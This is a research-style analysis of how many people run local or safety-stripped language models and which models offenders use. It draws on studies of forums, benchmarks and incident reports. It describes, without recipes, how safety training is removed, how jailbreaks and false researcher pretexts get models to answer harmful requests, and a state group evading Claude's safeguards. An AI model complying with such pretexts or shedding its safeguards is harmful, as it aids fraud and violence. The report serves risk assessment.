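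More recent scores suggest that small models have kept up. The testing company Artificial Analysis combines several tests into an Intelligence Index. HyperAI Super Neural's *Open-Source Small LLMs Reach GPT‑5‑Level Intelligence* reports that in April 2026 the 27-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 scored 42 on this index, level with OpenAI's GPT-5 at its medium setting. GPT-5 had come out eight months earlier. In August, Qwen 3.8 27B, two releases later at that size, scored 52. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, points out that this was only one point below GLM-5.2, which has 28 times as many parameters.

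By that comparison, Qwen 3.8 27B, which one person can run on one card, was roughly five or six months behind closed models in August. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4, a closed model that was 3.4 months older. The data are from mid-June, so GPT-5.4 dates from about early March, and Qwen 3.8 27B came within a point of the same level in August. The lag is approximate because GLM-5.2's own score moved from 51 to 53 between June and August. The best closed model had also reached 60 by June. Alibaba's much larger Qwen3.8-Max scored 58 in August, according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, so the home-sized model was clearly weaker even within its own family.

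The real lag is probably longer than the lag in scores. Epoch AI warned that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular tests. Inkling 2 Mini may be an example. It beats Qwen 3.8 27B on most published coding tests, but Botmonster Tech reports that it ranked lower in the first independent test of real coding work, where it read the code but didn't edit any files. Small models can also take a long time to reach their scores. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B* gives an average of almost 29 minutes per task at a high reasoning setting and describes the model as notably slow. Someone who shortens the reasoning to save time or memory probably won't get the same results.

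People who use these models for work find them useful but unreliable. Migdał (2026), in *Qwen 3.6 27B is the sweet spot for local development*, was disappointed by earlier local models and called this one the first that made sense as a general intelligence, though it made the laptop uncomfortably hot. Ellis (2026), who runs a small software company, reports in *Local Qwen isn't a worse Opus, it's a different tool* that a professional card bought for local models paid for itself within two or three months. Ellis still doesn't trust the models to work unsupervised. They sometimes repeat themselves endlessly or make things up, most often when quantized to fit a consumer card. Even a card with plenty of memory can perform disappointingly, which Tom's Hardware's *Benchmarking Qwen 3.8 27B on RTX 5090 and beyond* attributes to severe bottlenecks in the software that runs the model.

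How much this matters depends on the task. An 8-billion-parameter model can write a fluent email in many languages, which is enough for a good deal of fraud. The weaknesses that Ellis describes show up in long programming jobs, where one mistake can spoil hours of work. Most machines that can run a language model are therefore sufficient for the easy kinds of harm, but harm that requires sustained technical work is harder to do at home.

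### Why people choose local or hosted models

Privacy, cost and control are the usual reasons for running a model locally. A law firm may not want to send a client's documents to another company. A developer may want a model that won't change or disappear when a provider updates its service. Some users want a model that doesn't refuse requests, for example to write lawful erotica or to commit crimes. Surveys have measured how many developers use open models much better than why they use them, so the share of users with each motive is uncertain.

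The proportions matter because the selection factor depends largely on why people choose local models. It also depends on the effort involved. Someone with a mild preference for privacy may give up when an installation fails, while someone banned by a provider has more reason to keep trying. Easier software would therefore probably bring in more people with ordinary reasons, and the share of local users with bad intentions could fall even as the number of such users rose.

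Saving money is a weaker reason to run a model at home than it first appears. Most people who use free chatbots have no bill to cut. Epoch AI put the price of a 32 GB RTX 5090 at just under $2,500 in August 2025, which would pay for more than ten years of a $20 monthly subscription, before electricity. The same money would cover only about a year of a $200 subscription, so a heavy user can save money, as Ellis did with a business's workload. Bartlett found a median price of $300 for a used RTX 3060 across 107 sales, equal to 15 months of the $20 subscription, but the card's 12 GB of memory can't hold a 27-billion-parameter model without severe quantization. Anyone who already owns a gaming computer pays almost nothing extra.

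Hosted services also work on a phone, need no setup and usually give better answers. For many people, any one of these would be reason enough to use a hosted service instead of running a model at home.

For developers, setup and upkeep seem to be bigger obstacles than quality. SlashData found that developers who use open models rarely complained about model performance compared with other problems, yet they were less likely than users of closed models to have their models in production (51% against 63%). Production rates for open models varied little with company size, from 53% to 57%, while rates for closed models rose with size from 54% to 73%. SlashData concludes that companies can't solve the problem just by spending more. A hobbyist doesn't have to serve thousands of customers, but also has no colleagues to help when an update breaks something.

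### What could change uptake

Programs such as Ollama and LM Studio have already made installation simple, so easier installation has probably had much of its effect on how many people run models at home. The remaining difficulty is knowing which model will fit on a given computer and what to do when it runs slowly, and better software could handle both.

Phones and laptops with built-in models could put a language model on hundreds of millions of devices without their owners choosing one. These models would add little to misuse, because they have to be small, and the device's maker chooses the model and can keep its safety training.

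Higher prices for hosted models have a more direct effect. *AI Got Expensive. Now What?*, on the Mozilla.ai blog, describes more teams returning to local models after cloud AI prices changed in 2026. Cheap hosted open-weight models limit this effect because they offer much of the same saving.

The 2026 memory shortage is the strongest force in the other direction, because it raises the price of the part that local models need most. TechRadar reports that Nvidia, the largest maker of graphics chips, was raising the price of the memory it supplies with them, and that some of its cards might cost up to 30% more in South Korea. Reports there suggested the shortage would continue into 2027. Buyers on small budgets had few good options even before these increases. BottleneckPC tracked 26 recent cards in September, and only two had 24 GB of memory or more. Of the five that cost under $300, four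 had 8 GB and the other had 10 GB.

Ordinary computer memory, which can hold the part of a model that doesn't fit on the card, may be affected too. Tom's Hardware's *Steam Survey shockwaves felt as proportion of 32GB RAM systems drops* reports that the share of Steam machines with 32 GB of memory fell by more than 5%. Few people remove memory from a working computer, so a change in who answered the survey probably explains much of the drop.

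The shortage affects people who need to buy hardware, but those who already own it still benefit as models improve. An RTX 3090 from 2020 can now run Qwen 3.8 27B, which is far more capable than anything its first owners could run on it. In *The Desktop Frontier*, Osman (2026) predicts that a model as capable as GLM-5.2 will run on a single 32 GB card by late 2027, and calls this conservative. Qwen 3.8 27B already nearly matched GLM-5.2 on the Intelligence Index in August 2026. The index may not capture some advantages of a large model, such as knowledge of obscure facts, so the forecast could still be about right for real work. Even if nobody buys another card, the 9 to 13 million Steam machines that can run a 27-billion-parameter model are likely to become more useful for every purpose, including harmful ones.

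Renting a server removes the hardware limit for anyone who can pay. Karpathy's $100 training run used a machine with eight data-centre chips, at about $25 an hour. Such chips commonly have 80 GB of memory each, so eight provide 640 GB, enough to hold GLM-5.2 at 4 bits with ample working space. Ten hours would cost about $250, less than a used RTX 3060, and a week would cost about $4,200. Kimi K3 would need three of these machines, at about $75 an hour.

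Most people have no reason to buy a machine that can run the largest models, because hosting companies offer the same models for a small charge per request. Buying one makes sense for a company with confidential data and steady work for the machine, and for anyone who wants to use one of the largest models without a provider reading the prompts. It costs too much for casual experiments, but a criminal group that expects to earn more than a few thousand dollars could afford it.

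## Models with their safety training removed: supply and demand

Anyone who has a model's weights can cheaply remove its safety training. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) cites a team that stripped most of the safeguards from a 70-billion-parameter model for less than $200 with 2024 technology. Software has since automated much of the work. Most people who want a model without safety training can download one that has already been modified.

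Several groups of researchers have counted the files of these models and found thousands. Those counts don't show how many local users choose a safety-stripped model or how many of those users mean harm, and an estimate of misuse needs both numbers.

### How many there are

*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), by the security research company 10a Labs, contains the most detailed count of these models. 10a Labs searched Hugging Face for 55 terms that suggest missing safeguards, some of them Chinese or Japanese, and collected everything published by 15 prolific producers. This gave 17,727 candidates from January 2024 to early March 2026, which 10a Labs sorted using OpenAI's GPT-5. GPT-5 rejected 30% as false matches and divided the rest into 3,471 original stripped models, 8,164 repackaged copies (mostly quantized versions for ordinary computers), 547 merged models and 178 sets of training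 data. GPT-5 made only one pass and nobody checked a sample by hand, so the error rate is unknown.

Output rose from about 89 original models a month to about 338 after automated software appeared in November 2025. The number of accounts that had produced at least one stripped model grew from about 640 to 1,055 in four and a half months, with first-time producers appearing about three times as fast as before. That is still only about one producer for every 6,600 local users, based on the earlier best guess of 7 million users.

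A fourfold rise in output does not necessarily mean a fourfold rise in use, because a person needs only one model that works. The supply is also hard to reduce. Three accounts made 52% of the repackaged copies. One of those accounts has since disappeared from Hugging Face along with its 936 copies, but according to 10a Labs, other copies of those models are still available elsewhere.

Most local users could run many of these models. About 41% of the entries that 10a Labs found have 3 to 8 billion parameters, a size most gaming computers can run.

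Two other studies report very different totals, but both totals include many repackaged copies, and all three studies are consistent with a few thousand distinct models. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, found 11,598 "uncensored" models by tracing which models and training data each one came from. About 75% of these are compressed copies, which leaves fewer than 3,000 others. Sokhansanj found 8,608 by searching for keywords. More than half of these are in a file format for home computers, which leaves about 4,000.

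Some of those models never had their safety training removed. Sokhansanj's search terms included "roleplay", which describes a use, not a change to safety training. Lin and colleagues counted ordinary models released without safeguards, and the most popular model on their list, with 20 million downloads, is an ordinary release from the French company Mistral. The number has also grown since those studies. WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), a report from the American broadcaster NPR, says that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models made with one popular removal technique in May 2026, compared with about 600 in 2024.

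### How readily they answer

Stripped models answer far more harmful requests than ordinary models do. Sokhansanj's *Uncensored AI in the Wild* tested 20 stripped models and five ordinary ones on 50 unsafe requests. The stripped models complied fully or partly with 80.0% of the requests and the ordinary ones with 19.2%. The paper's preprint gave 74.1% and 18.8%, and 10a Labs quotes the 74.1% figure. Lin and colleagues used different requests with 84 uncensored models and 22 ordinary ones, and got 69% and 23%.

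Some of Sokhansanj's requests broke only Chinese rules on political speech, such as one for a poem praising Tibetan independence. The gap between ordinary and stripped models was wider for requests for harmful instructions, such as a script for defrauding elderly people. Ordinary models complied with almost none of these requests, while stripped models complied with more than 75%. Model size made no consistent difference, so a model small enough to run on a home computer can refuse as rarely as a much larger one.

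Tech Against Terrorism (2026), which works to counter terrorists' use of the internet, launched a benchmark in July 2026 that tests whether models will help with terrorism. The pilot graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models, 23 open-weight and four closed. Testers made each request once, without follow-up questions or attempts to trick the model. The two open-weight models with their safety training removed complied with 89% and 100% of requests.

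The ordinary models did badly too. About a third of all responses gave real help beyond what a web search would return. The two stripped models can't account for this, because they produced only about 7% of the responses, assuming every model got the same number of requests. In 15% of responses, the model warned the user about the danger and then supplied the material anyway. Closed models also gave harmful answers. The two safest models were Anthropic's Claude, which is closed, and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi.

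Models complied with 17% of requests when the user stated a harmful purpose and 42% of the same requests when the user claimed to be a researcher. The pilot covered only 26 of the 152 kinds of misuse that Tech Against Terrorism has listed, so these rates may not hold for the rest.

An offender who is willing to lie can often get help from an ordinary model, whether local or hosted. A model stripped of its safety training saves the trouble of rewording requests and is more reliable for someone who needs hundreds of answers. Any estimate that counts only users of stripped models will miss offenders who run ordinary models locally.

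### What removal does to quality

Removing a model's refusals can damage its other abilities, and the amount of damage depends on the task. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) compares six models of 8 to 32 billion parameters before and after removal on 1,000 multiple-choice general-knowledge questions. The largest drop was from 74.7% to 72.6%, and four of the six models scored slightly higher afterwards.

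Removing safety training lowers scores more on hard reasoning problems. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) reports tests of four models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and other difficult problems. With two exceptions, the stripped versions did worse, typically by 5% to 30% of the original score. A model that had solved 60% of the problems would solve between 42% and 57%. The drop is probably larger because a multiple-choice question needs only a single letter, while a reasoning problem needs many steps, and one mistake can make the answer wrong.

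Removal can also change a model's judgement on subjects that have nothing to do with refusals. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) compared two models with their stripped versions ("abliteration" is a common name for one kind of removal). All four predicted whether the shares of 60 companies on the Warsaw stock exchange would rise or fall in the coming week. Across 21,600 predictions, one stripped model forecast a rise 12.2 percentage points more often than its original, and the other 7.4 points more often. Both stripped models also used fewer words of doubt when they had to criticize their own predictions. They still followed instructions about as well as before, so this wasn't a general loss of ability. None of the four had any skill at predicting the market.

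These side effects hardly matter to someone writing scam messages. Sokhansanj found that only 2.6% of the stripped models' responses were nonsense and another 0.6% were errors. The side effects matter more for malware or laboratory work, where a model that reasons worse and expresses less doubt could lead an inexperienced user into mistakes they can't recognize. Weaker reasoning also widens the existing gap between models small enough to run at home and the best closed models.

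### How many people use them

No one has published a count of the people who run safety-stripped models. Download counts are the closest substitute, and they suggest that stripped models are a small part of the total. By September 2025, Sokhansanj's whole collection had 43.1 million downloads, with figures missing for about a tenth of the models. One ordinary model, a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen, had 38.4 million, and three ordinary Mistral models listed by Lin and colleagues had another 42.5 million between them. Together, these four models had nearly twice as many downloads as Sokhansanj's collection.

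This comparison probably understates how common stripped models are among individual users. Automated downloads inflate the figures for popular ordinary models, but few companies have a reason to build products on stripped models, so a larger share of their downloads may come from individuals.

Counting only copies for home computers should bring the figure closer to the number of local users, but the data are inconsistent. Sokhansanj reports 2.76 million downloads in the file format that Ollama and llama.cpp use. That is probably too low, because one account that mainly repackages models for home computers had 9.2 million downloads.

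These download totals are a poor guide to how many people use stripped models. The average exposed machine in SentinelLABS's scan of Ollama servers had about four models. If each user of stripped models had downloaded four of them, 43.1 million downloads would mean almost 11 million users, more than the best guess for local users of every kind. The 2.76 million would mean about 690,000 users, or roughly 10% of local users. The true share of local users who run stripped models could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1%, roughly the share of SentinelLABS's hosts with "uncensored" instructions, to 10% or higher.

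Some people who don't want to install a stripped model use one through an online service instead. Lin and colleagues identified 52 websites that offer such models, including a role-play service with more than 14,000 active users. 10a Labs describes a company that sells access to a stripped model for $0.20 per million input tokens.

The number of applications built on stripped models is a better sign of demand than the number of models. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, that use or recommend a stripped model. About 30 new ones appeared each month in mid-2024, and 140 to 188 a month by late 2025. The rise began before automated removal of safety training, around the time that stripped models became easy to install through Ollama, which 43% of the applications mention in their instructions. Easy installation therefore seems to have mattered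 more to developers than the number of models available. Most of these applications have a small audience. They average seven stars each, about 11,600 in total, and a star means only that someone bookmarked the application.

### What people want them for

Nobody appears to have surveyed users of stripped models about their motives, but the models' descriptions give some indication, because makers usually advertise what a model is good for. Lin and colleagues searched the descriptions for keywords and sorted the models into ten groups, with some models in more than one.

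| Purpose in the model's description | Models | Share of 11,598 |
|---|---|---|
| General uncensored use | 5,056 | 44% |
| Adult role-play | 3,446 | 30% |
| Sexual content | 2,411 | 21% |
| Adult stories | 2,369 | 20% |
| Violent content | 832 | 7% |
| Programming without restrictions | 807 | 7% |
| Attacks on computer systems | 413 | 4% |
| Medical advice and anatomy | 390 | 3% |
| Hateful or insulting speech | 238 | 2% |
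| Self-harm and mental health | 237 | 2% |

Most of the ten purposes that Lin and colleagues call malicious are lawful in many countries. Someone who wants a frank answer about anatomy or a violent scene for a novel isn't misusing a model. Models for attacking computer systems also have legitimate users, such as the security testers whom companies pay to break in and report weaknesses. The largest group, general use, gives no information about intent. The adult categories do include some serious harm. Lin and colleagues cite reports that the role-play service with 14,000 users hosted scenarios involving child sexual abuse, and its users kept finding ways around the rules against such scenarios.

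Role-play made up 52% of OpenRouter's open-weight tokens, which confirms that many people want fiction but is weak evidence about stripped models. *State of AI* classes nearly 60% of role-play across open and closed models together as role-playing games, 15.6% as help for writers and 15.4% as adult content. If open-weight models had the same mix, adult content made up about 8% of their tokens. The true figure could be higher, because OpenRouter classified text only from users who had agreed to it in return for a discount, and people writing erotica may have been less willing to agree.

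Almost none of this role-play needed a stripped model. In October 2025, Sokhansanj found only one stripped model among the 529 on OpenRouter. Closed models also handled 42% of role-play tokens in late 2025. So most people who want fiction can get it from an ordinary model, and those who take the trouble to install a stripped one may want something that ordinary models refuse, which could be lawful erotica or something much worse.

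Some professional users also need fewer refusals. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* argues that soldiers have to understand terrorist tactics to defend against them, so a model that refuses questions about those tactics fails at its job. The 2026 paper includes refusal tests of 31 public models. WYSU quotes a researcher who says the police could use an altered model to simulate possible attacks. Other people object to refusals on principle. The developer of one removal program told NPR that a few companies shouldn't decide what is acceptable, and that unrestricted models available only to the powerful would entrench their power. Someone who agrees might remove a model's safety training without planning any crime.

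The applications on GitHub provide the most direct evidence of harmful intent. GPT-5 classed 411 of the 1,643, or 25%, as explicitly malicious. This category included hacking, fraud and malware, but also any content that exploited the lack of safeguards, which could cover lawful erotica. GPT-5 classed the other 1,232 as "ambiguous", because the classification had no category for harmless programs. Of all the applications, 37% were general chatbots, 16% were security tools, 16% processed documents, and only nine were dedicated malware generators.

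Lin and colleagues reached a very different result in a smaller, earlier study of the same website. Two security professionals reviewed the candidates by hand and found 229 applications that used uncensored models. They judged most to be benign and only 14, or 6%, to be malicious. All 14 were for adult role-play or adult stories, including a chatbot that imitates Hitler, and none was for hacking. If lawful adult fiction doesn't count as misuse, the share of programs designed for serious harm could be close to zero in this study, compared with as much as 25% in 10a Labs' study. Real change in the year or so between the studies may explain some of the gap, but the different definitions probably explain much of it.

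Neither percentage measures the share of people who misuse models. A malicious program may be used only by its author, while a harmless-looking chatbot can help thousands of people write fraudulent messages. The count of malicious applications also misses people who commit crimes with an ordinary chat program and people who keep their code private. The share of stripped-model users who misuse them could therefore be far higher or lower than 25%. Among all local users, the share is almost certainly lower than 25%, since most of them seem to run ordinary models.

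## Which models offenders have been found using

Another way to study misuse is to start with offenders and find out which models they use. Cybercriminals discuss their tools on forums, AI companies report the hackers they catch, and journalists describe what suspects typed into chatbots. Most of this evidence concerns hosted services, partly because offenders use them often and partly because misuse is much easier to discover there.

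### What cybercriminals say on their forums

Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, examined how people on cybercrime forums use AI. They took 97,895 discussion threads from an archive of more than 100 million posts. The threads began between November 2022, the month ChatGPT came out, and 10 December 2025. All of them matched a list of AI terms, but the list included common words such as "model" and "prompt", so far fewer threads were about AI.

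The researchers read 3,203 threads closely. They sampled 600 at random and used an open-weight language model, gpt-oss-20b, to find the other 2,603 by looking for discussion of "vibe coding" (writing software by describing it to an AI). They ran the model locally for four days to keep sensitive data under their control. About 80% of the threads it picked were relevant, but when it also had to classify the type of discussion, it almost always misclassified it.

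Most forum members who used AI used ordinary hosted products. ChatGPT appeared in more threads than any other product the researchers searched for. People used chatbots to fill spam websites, write e-books for sale, run social media bots and keep up conversations in romance scams, often for a few hundred dollars a week at best. Skilled programmers saved some time on routine code. Beginners got little out of AI and did better with the ready-made scripts already circulating on the forums. The researchers saw no credible account of anyone using a language model to find a new security flaw.

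Chatbots made for crime drew a lot of curiosity but had little success. Sellers advertised these "dark" models, such as WormGPT, on most of the big forums until late 2024. Many members asked for free access, but Hughes and colleagues found no significant evidence that the tools helped anyone learn to hack or write working malware. They cite two earlier studies in support. Dupont, Whelan and Paquette found very little successful use of custom-made criminal chatbots in 160 threads. Lin, Cui and colleagues found that 212 criminal services relied on only eight underlying services.

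When the people behind one well-known criminal chatbot closed it, they wrote that it was just an unrestricted ChatGPT and that it ran on GPT-J 6B, a small open-weight model. Its customers were therefore using an open-weight model hosted by the seller. The big AI companies could not monitor them, but the seller could read their prompts, and police could seize the seller's records.

GNET, a research network that studies extremists' use of technology, gives more weight to this trade. It describes a market in which organized criminals buy "dark" models without guardrails or with illegal uses built in. Both accounts can be true, because a product can sell well without being very useful. Organized groups may also get better results than the amateurs on open forums, whom Hughes and colleagues mainly observed.

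### The turn to offline models

Forum members also tried to jailbreak mainstream chatbots, which means wording a request so that the model ignores its safety training. This became harder after late 2024. Working methods were difficult to find and usually lasted a few days or a week before the companies blocked them.

Some of the discussion then moved to models that run offline. A jailbreak for a downloaded model keeps working indefinitely, because no company can repair the copy on someone's computer. But Hughes and colleagues report that these models were slower and generally much less capable than hosted ones, needed powerful hardware, and didn't improve over time.

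It is odd that people were sharing jailbreaks for offline models, since they could have downloaded a safety-stripped model that needs none. Perhaps many didn't know that such models existed, or found that the stripped ones worked less well. Although stripped models are easy to get on Hugging Face, they don't seem to have been the obvious choice on these forums.

The study contains one clear but second-hand report of criminals running a local model. In a discussion of sexual chat scams in the second quarter of 2025, a member described seeing people give their "local AI" a profile, photographs and videos and let it answer messages by itself. The member added that a complicated question was enough to expose it. This use is unsurprising, because the task needs many fluent messages and little technical skill.

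### What changed in 2026

Hughes and colleagues later extended their data to 10 July 2026, and the number of matching threads rose to 175,290. The total grew by about 11,000 threads a month, up from about 2,600 before. Some of the increase may come from older threads that later matched the search terms, but it fits what they saw when they read 575 threads from the new sample.

The main change was that forum members began using Claude widely for programming in January, at about the same time as ordinary software companies. They mostly used it for the routine code that any online business needs. Beginners still complained that they couldn't get anything useful out of it, and people who had finished projects often complained that they couldn't make money from them. Jailbreaks became more elaborate as companies blocked the simple ones.

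This was a move towards a closed, hosted model, and the researchers describe no similar growth in local use. Forum members bought resold accounts and asked for help getting around bans so they could stay on hosted services, and they lost money to swindlers who pretended to sell access to Claude. They apparently thought a better model was worth the risk that a company would notice them. The risk may also have seemed small, because code for a fraudulent shop looks much like code for an honest one.

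The study's biggest limitation is that it covers only forums anyone can join, and private groups and professional gangs may behave differently. The researchers reply that if AI had transformed cybercrime anywhere, they would expect to see people selling AI-based tools and services on the open forums too. That argument is reasonable for paid tools but weaker for local models. Someone who wants a model stripped of its safeguards can download one free from a public website, along with instructions, and has little reason to buy or discuss it on a criminal forum.

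### Fraud discussions on Dread

A second study covers people who take more care to hide. In *All the Pieces Matter!*, Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026) searched 67,976 posts and 305,048 comments for 32 AI-related terms. The posts and comments date from February 2018 to January 2026 and come from nine fraud communities on Dread, a discussion site that users can reach only through Tor, software that conceals their location.

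Only 1,102 posts and comments, or 0.30%, contained any of the terms. The rate rose roughly twentyfold after ChatGPT's release, but from a very low level. One hacking community accounted for 62% of the matches. The communities about exploiting banks and laundering money, where fraudsters discuss the last steps of a crime, had eight matches in total.

ChatGPT was again the most common product, with 375 matches. Five criminal chatbots, including WormGPT, had 109 altogether. Llama and Ollama are the terms that best indicate interest in running a model oneself, but Sundriyal and colleagues report them only as part of a group of 968 matches that also includes ChatGPT and Claude. Subtracting 375 for ChatGPT and 219 for the abbreviation "LLM" leaves at most 374 for Llama and Ollama, or about one in every thousand posts and comments.

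The researchers list the terms from most to least frequent, and Llama and Ollama come ahead of Grok, Claude and Gemini. Hugging Face comes ahead of OpenAI in the list of companies, although that list had only 62 matches. People on Dread therefore seem to have talked about open-weight models more than about most of ChatGPT's hosted rivals, which would make sense for people who already use Tor to avoid surveillance.

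Mentions don't measure use, though, because someone may name Ollama to recommend it, ask what it is or complain about it, and a fraudster who uses a local model every day may never mention it. Sundriyal and colleagues say they can't tell whether AI is rare in the later stages of fraud or whether the people involved just don't discuss it. Neither forum study can therefore show what share of offenders use local models, but the studies do make it unlikely that local models were the usual choice among people who post on the forums.

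### State hackers and malware

AI companies publish reports about hackers they have caught using their services. In January 2025, Google reported that government-backed groups from several countries had used Gemini, a closed model that Google hosts, mostly for research, translation and help with code. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude, which is also closed and hosted, in attempts to break into about 30 organizations. The group got around Claude's safeguards partly by claiming to be doing legitimate security testing.

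The espionage case drew attention because Anthropic said Claude had done most of the work with little human direction. Hughes and colleagues note that, by Anthropic's own account, Claude mainly coordinated existing hacking tools and didn't invent new methods. They also cite a rebuttal that pointed to a high failure rate.

A state-backed group could afford to rent servers and run the largest open-weight models in private, but this one used Claude, whose owner could watch the group and eventually shut it out. It presumably did so because Claude was better at the task. A group that ran its own model would not appear in Anthropic's report, so the case shows only that some well-funded hackers accept the risk of exposure.

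Some malware queries a language model while running. In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency response team described a program called LameHug and linked it, with moderate confidence, to a Russian state hacking group. LameHug sent requests to a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model through Hugging Face's online service. Qwen is open-weight, but this was hosted use, so Hugging Face could in principle have seen and blocked the requests.

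A month later, the security company ESET announced that it had found PromptLock, ransomware designed to use gpt-oss-20b through Ollama. Researchers at New York University had made it as a prototype to study the danger, though it initially looked like the first criminal program built around a local model. Of these two cases, the only real attack was the one that used a hosted model.

Attackers have a practical reason to use a hosted model in malware, which is that most victims' computers couldn't run a 32-billion-parameter model. Even at 4 bits per parameter, it takes up about 16 GB. An attacker could instead run the model on a rented server and have the malware contact it, which would count as local use.

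### Other people's servers

Offenders can also use a model that someone else is running. Scans have found thousands of Ollama servers that their owners left open to the internet. In January 2026, Pillar Security reported that criminals were searching for unprotected AI systems and reselling access to them.

This falls between hosted and local use, because the offender has no account that a provider could close but doesn't control the machine either. The owner could read the prompts and switch the server off, but an owner who hasn't noticed that the server is open probably won't notice a stranger using it. Any count of people who install models would leave out these offenders. They also make prompts found on exposed servers harder to interpret, because a criminal prompt may not be the owner's.

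### Terrorism and mass violence

Tech Against Terrorism, the group behind the benchmark of models' answers to terrorist requests, also tracks real incidents in which AI served as an "operational assistant". The tracker covers terrorism, violent extremism and mass violence. According to Deutscher Präventionstag (2026), a German crime-prevention organization, it lists more than 30 public cases, involving at least 11 AI tools and more than 70 deaths. Many of those deaths might have happened without AI.

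These totals don't separate hosted models from local ones, but several well-known cases involved hosted services. A study summarized by the news site United with Israel links ChatGPT to an explosion in Las Vegas and a case at an Israeli police station. CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, describes a user of a chat server run by Islamic State who claimed to be using the free version of ChatGPT in December 2022, within weeks of its release.

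Reports of the same case can differ about what the AI did. United with Israel says that the man accused of starting the Palisades fire in California in January 2025 used ChatGPT to plan the arson. The German broadcaster DW says that he had it make pictures of cities on fire and asked it who would be legally liable if a dropped cigarette started a blaze. These uses are compatible with planning, but they don't show that ChatGPT helped anyone start a fire. A tracker that relies on public reports has to decide which of the reported uses count as operational assistance.

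*AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025* (Broekaert and Webber, 2025) describes a notable rise in cases, and DW lists attacks and foiled plots in the United States, Canada, Israel, Finland, France and Austria. Some increase would have happened even if AI were useless to attackers, because about half of American adults use chatbots. Investigators should therefore expect to find a chatbot account on a suspect's phone, just as they expect a search history.

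### Abuse imagery as a contrasting case

Local models seem to matter much more in producing child sexual abuse images. These are image generators, not language models, but their use suggests that offenders turn to local models when they have strong reasons to avoid hosted services.

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material and has it removed, warned in 2023 that offenders could download everything they needed and then make images offline, where nobody could detect them. Davy and Lundrigan's 2024 study of posts on dark-web forums, which Hughes and colleagues cite, found that offenders were fine-tuning models to make this material and to get around built-in restrictions. This kind of fine-tuning is easy to do privately only when the weights are available.

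Local use is more attractive to offenders for images than for text. Stable Diffusion, the best-known early open image model, has only about a billion parameters and runs on an ordinary gaming card, so hardware is a smaller obstacle. Mainstream hosted services usually refuse these image requests, which are harder to disguise than harmful text requests that can pass as ordinary requests for a business letter or a piece of code. The images are themselves illegal in many countries, so even one on a company's server can be evidence of a serious crime.

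In its 2023 report, the IWF counted 20,254 AI-generated images on one dark-web forum. It assessed the 11,108 that seemed most likely to be criminal and judged 2,978 of them to break British law. DailyAI's *New report reveals how generative AI is being harnessed by terrorists* is less cautious, saying the IWF found over 20,000 AI-generated images of child sexual abuse on the forum in a month. More recently, the IWF reported finding 3,440 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, compared with 13 in 2024.

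These figures don't show how many offenders there are, because one person with a graphics card can make thousands of images. They also don't show which model made each image. Hosted tools also contribute. GNET mentions a wide range of "nudify" apps, which create fake nude pictures of real people. In early 2026, people used Grok's image generator on the social network X to make sexualized images of real people without their consent. Hughes and colleagues use that case to argue that a popular service with weak safeguards can cause harm on a scale that specialists with altered models can't easily match.

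The comparison with imagery suggests that offenders will move to local models when a good enough model runs on their hardware and they find hosted services either useless or too dangerous. Image generation met these conditions by 2023. For most fraud, hosted chatbots still work well enough that offenders have little reason to switch.

### Why hosted cases are easier to find

The documented cases came to light in very different ways, and this affects which kinds of model appear among them.

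| Case | Model | Where it ran | How it became known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | Claude | Hosted | Anthropic detected it |
| LameHug malware, 2025 | Qwen | Hosted open-weight | Investigators examined the malware |
| PromptLock, 2025 | gpt-oss-20b | Local, in a research prototype | ESET found a copy |
| Criminal chatbot | GPT-J 6B | The seller's service | The sellers said so |
| Sexual chat scams, 2025 | Not named | Local | A forum member mentioned it |
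| Palisades fire | ChatGPT | Hosted | Criminal investigation |
| Abuse images, 2023 | Open image models | Local use reported as a main route | IWF analysts searched a forum |

A company that hosts a model can search millions of conversations for signs of crime and publish what it finds, but nobody can do this for local models. Their misuse becomes known only when police seize a computer, someone leaks information or admits to it, or investigators recover malware that contains a reference to the model. Emails that an offender writes with a local model contain no such reference.

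If local cases are much less likely to become known than hosted ones, many offenders could be using local models even if every known case involves a hosted model. Suppose investigators had 30 cases, all involving hosted models. If hosted and local cases were equally likely to become known, it would be hard to believe that more than about 10% of offenders used local models. At a 10% share, all 30 cases would be hosted only about one time in 24. But if a local case were only a tenth as likely to become known, half of all offenders could be using local models and all 30 cases would still be hosted about one time in 17.

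The bias is probably weaker for violent attacks than for cybercrime. Police usually identify the attacker whatever software was involved, then search the attacker's devices, where they could find a local model. But a suspect can delete a local chat history, while a hosted service may keep a copy and hand it over to a court. Investigators may also not recognize a model file, or have no reason to mention it publicly.

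Existing systems for tracking terrorist material don't show which models offenders use. Heath (2026) points out in *Closing the Gap* that the main database technology companies share for this purpose identifies known pieces of content and doesn't record signs that someone has misused a model. It may help a company recognize a propaganda video, but it won't show whether the maker used a hosted service or a home computer.

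Published reports are also biased in ways that can make AI misuse of every kind look more common than it is. Hughes and colleagues warn that security companies have an incentive to present small experiments as major threats. AI companies also choose which cases to describe, and a dramatic attack by a foreign state makes a more interesting report than many routine attempts at fraud. Published cases are therefore a poor guide to typical misuse.

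### Do offenders prefer simple, familiar tools?

Direct evidence is scarce, so much of the disagreement about local models depends on what people expect offenders to want. Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin (2026) argue in *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?* that terrorists usually choose technology that is cheap, reliable, easy to get and easy to adapt. They draw on two earlier lists of what attracts violent groups to a technology, which also include being hard to detect and having several uses. Nobody has tested either list empirically.

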